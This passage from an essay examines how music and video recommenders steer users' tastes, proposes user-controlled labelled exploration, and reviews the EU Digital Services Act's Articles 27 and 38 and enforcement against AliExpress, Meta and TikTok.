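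In practice, undirected exploration also shows a user too little of any one genre for her to develop a taste for it. If a music service chose 0.7% of its songs at random, roughly the share on Kuaishou, and one in ten songs in its catalogue were jazz, only 0.07% of the songs it played her would be random jazz. She would have to hear about 43,000 songs to hear thirty of these. To introduce her to jazz within a few months, the service would have to concentrate its exploration on jazz, which would mean steering her.

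The draw's unpredictability therefore matters less than whether the probabilities respond to the listener's weaknesses and whether she has any say in setting them. A uniform lottery doesn't respond to her weaknesses, but it gives her no say. She can't use what she knows about what she might like, and a random song gives her no reason to listen to it, so the lottery engages her judgement no more than an optimised feed does.

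A listener could control the randomisation herself. Suppose the service lets a pop fan ask for one jazz song in ten over her next 300 songs, chosen at random and labelled. She would hear thirty jazz songs, know why her taste was changing, and be able to stop. At first she would enjoy the music somewhat less, since her average affinity would fall from 0.8 with only pop to 0.66. She would decide whether to accept that loss, whereas in an ordinary experiment the platform decides for her.

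This arrangement would satisfy Ashton and Franklin's concern for what people want to want, and would count as reflective choice on Sunstein's account. It doesn't remove the platform's influence, because the platform still has to decide whether to suggest jazz, folk or nothing to people who haven't asked. But an open offer that a user can decline is easier to defend than a change in her feed that she never notices.

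### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates information and choice more directly than changes in taste. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from most small companies, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems. They must say which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site or app that shows the recommendations.

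Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed, a list of the most popular items or a uniformly random selection can meet this requirement.

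These rules would help the listener only a little. Under Article 27 she would learn roughly why she keeps hearing pop, but the service wouldn't have to give her a way to ask for jazz. The alternative under Article 38 could be a chart of hits with even less jazz. Neither article limits how far a recommender may change her preferences.

Enforcement of the right to choose has been limited but has had some effect. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender systems. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible feed without profiling. It also ordered the apps to remember this choice, because they had been switching people back to the personalised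 feed.

The Commission has addressed repetition through other parts of the Act, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. In November 2026, it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's account, in which the system treats repeated watching and liking as signs of interest and recommends more of the same, even when the videos are about weight loss or sadness. This mechanism closely resembles the feedback loop in the models.

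The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings. According to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026), the Commission had already issued preliminary findings in the same proceedings on addictive design in February 2026 and on the protection of minors in July. The Commission also objected to addictive design at Instagram and Facebook in July. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation, infinite scrolling and autoplay among the features concerned.

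A company can examine the evidence and reply to a preliminary finding before the European Commission makes any final decision, as the Commission explained in a separate case about scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The TikTok case concerns repeated exposure and the danger to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the feed changed what anyone likes, which researchers have found hard to establish. For the same reason, the case doesn't protect someone whose tastes narrow harmlessly, such as a listener who ends up listening only to pop.
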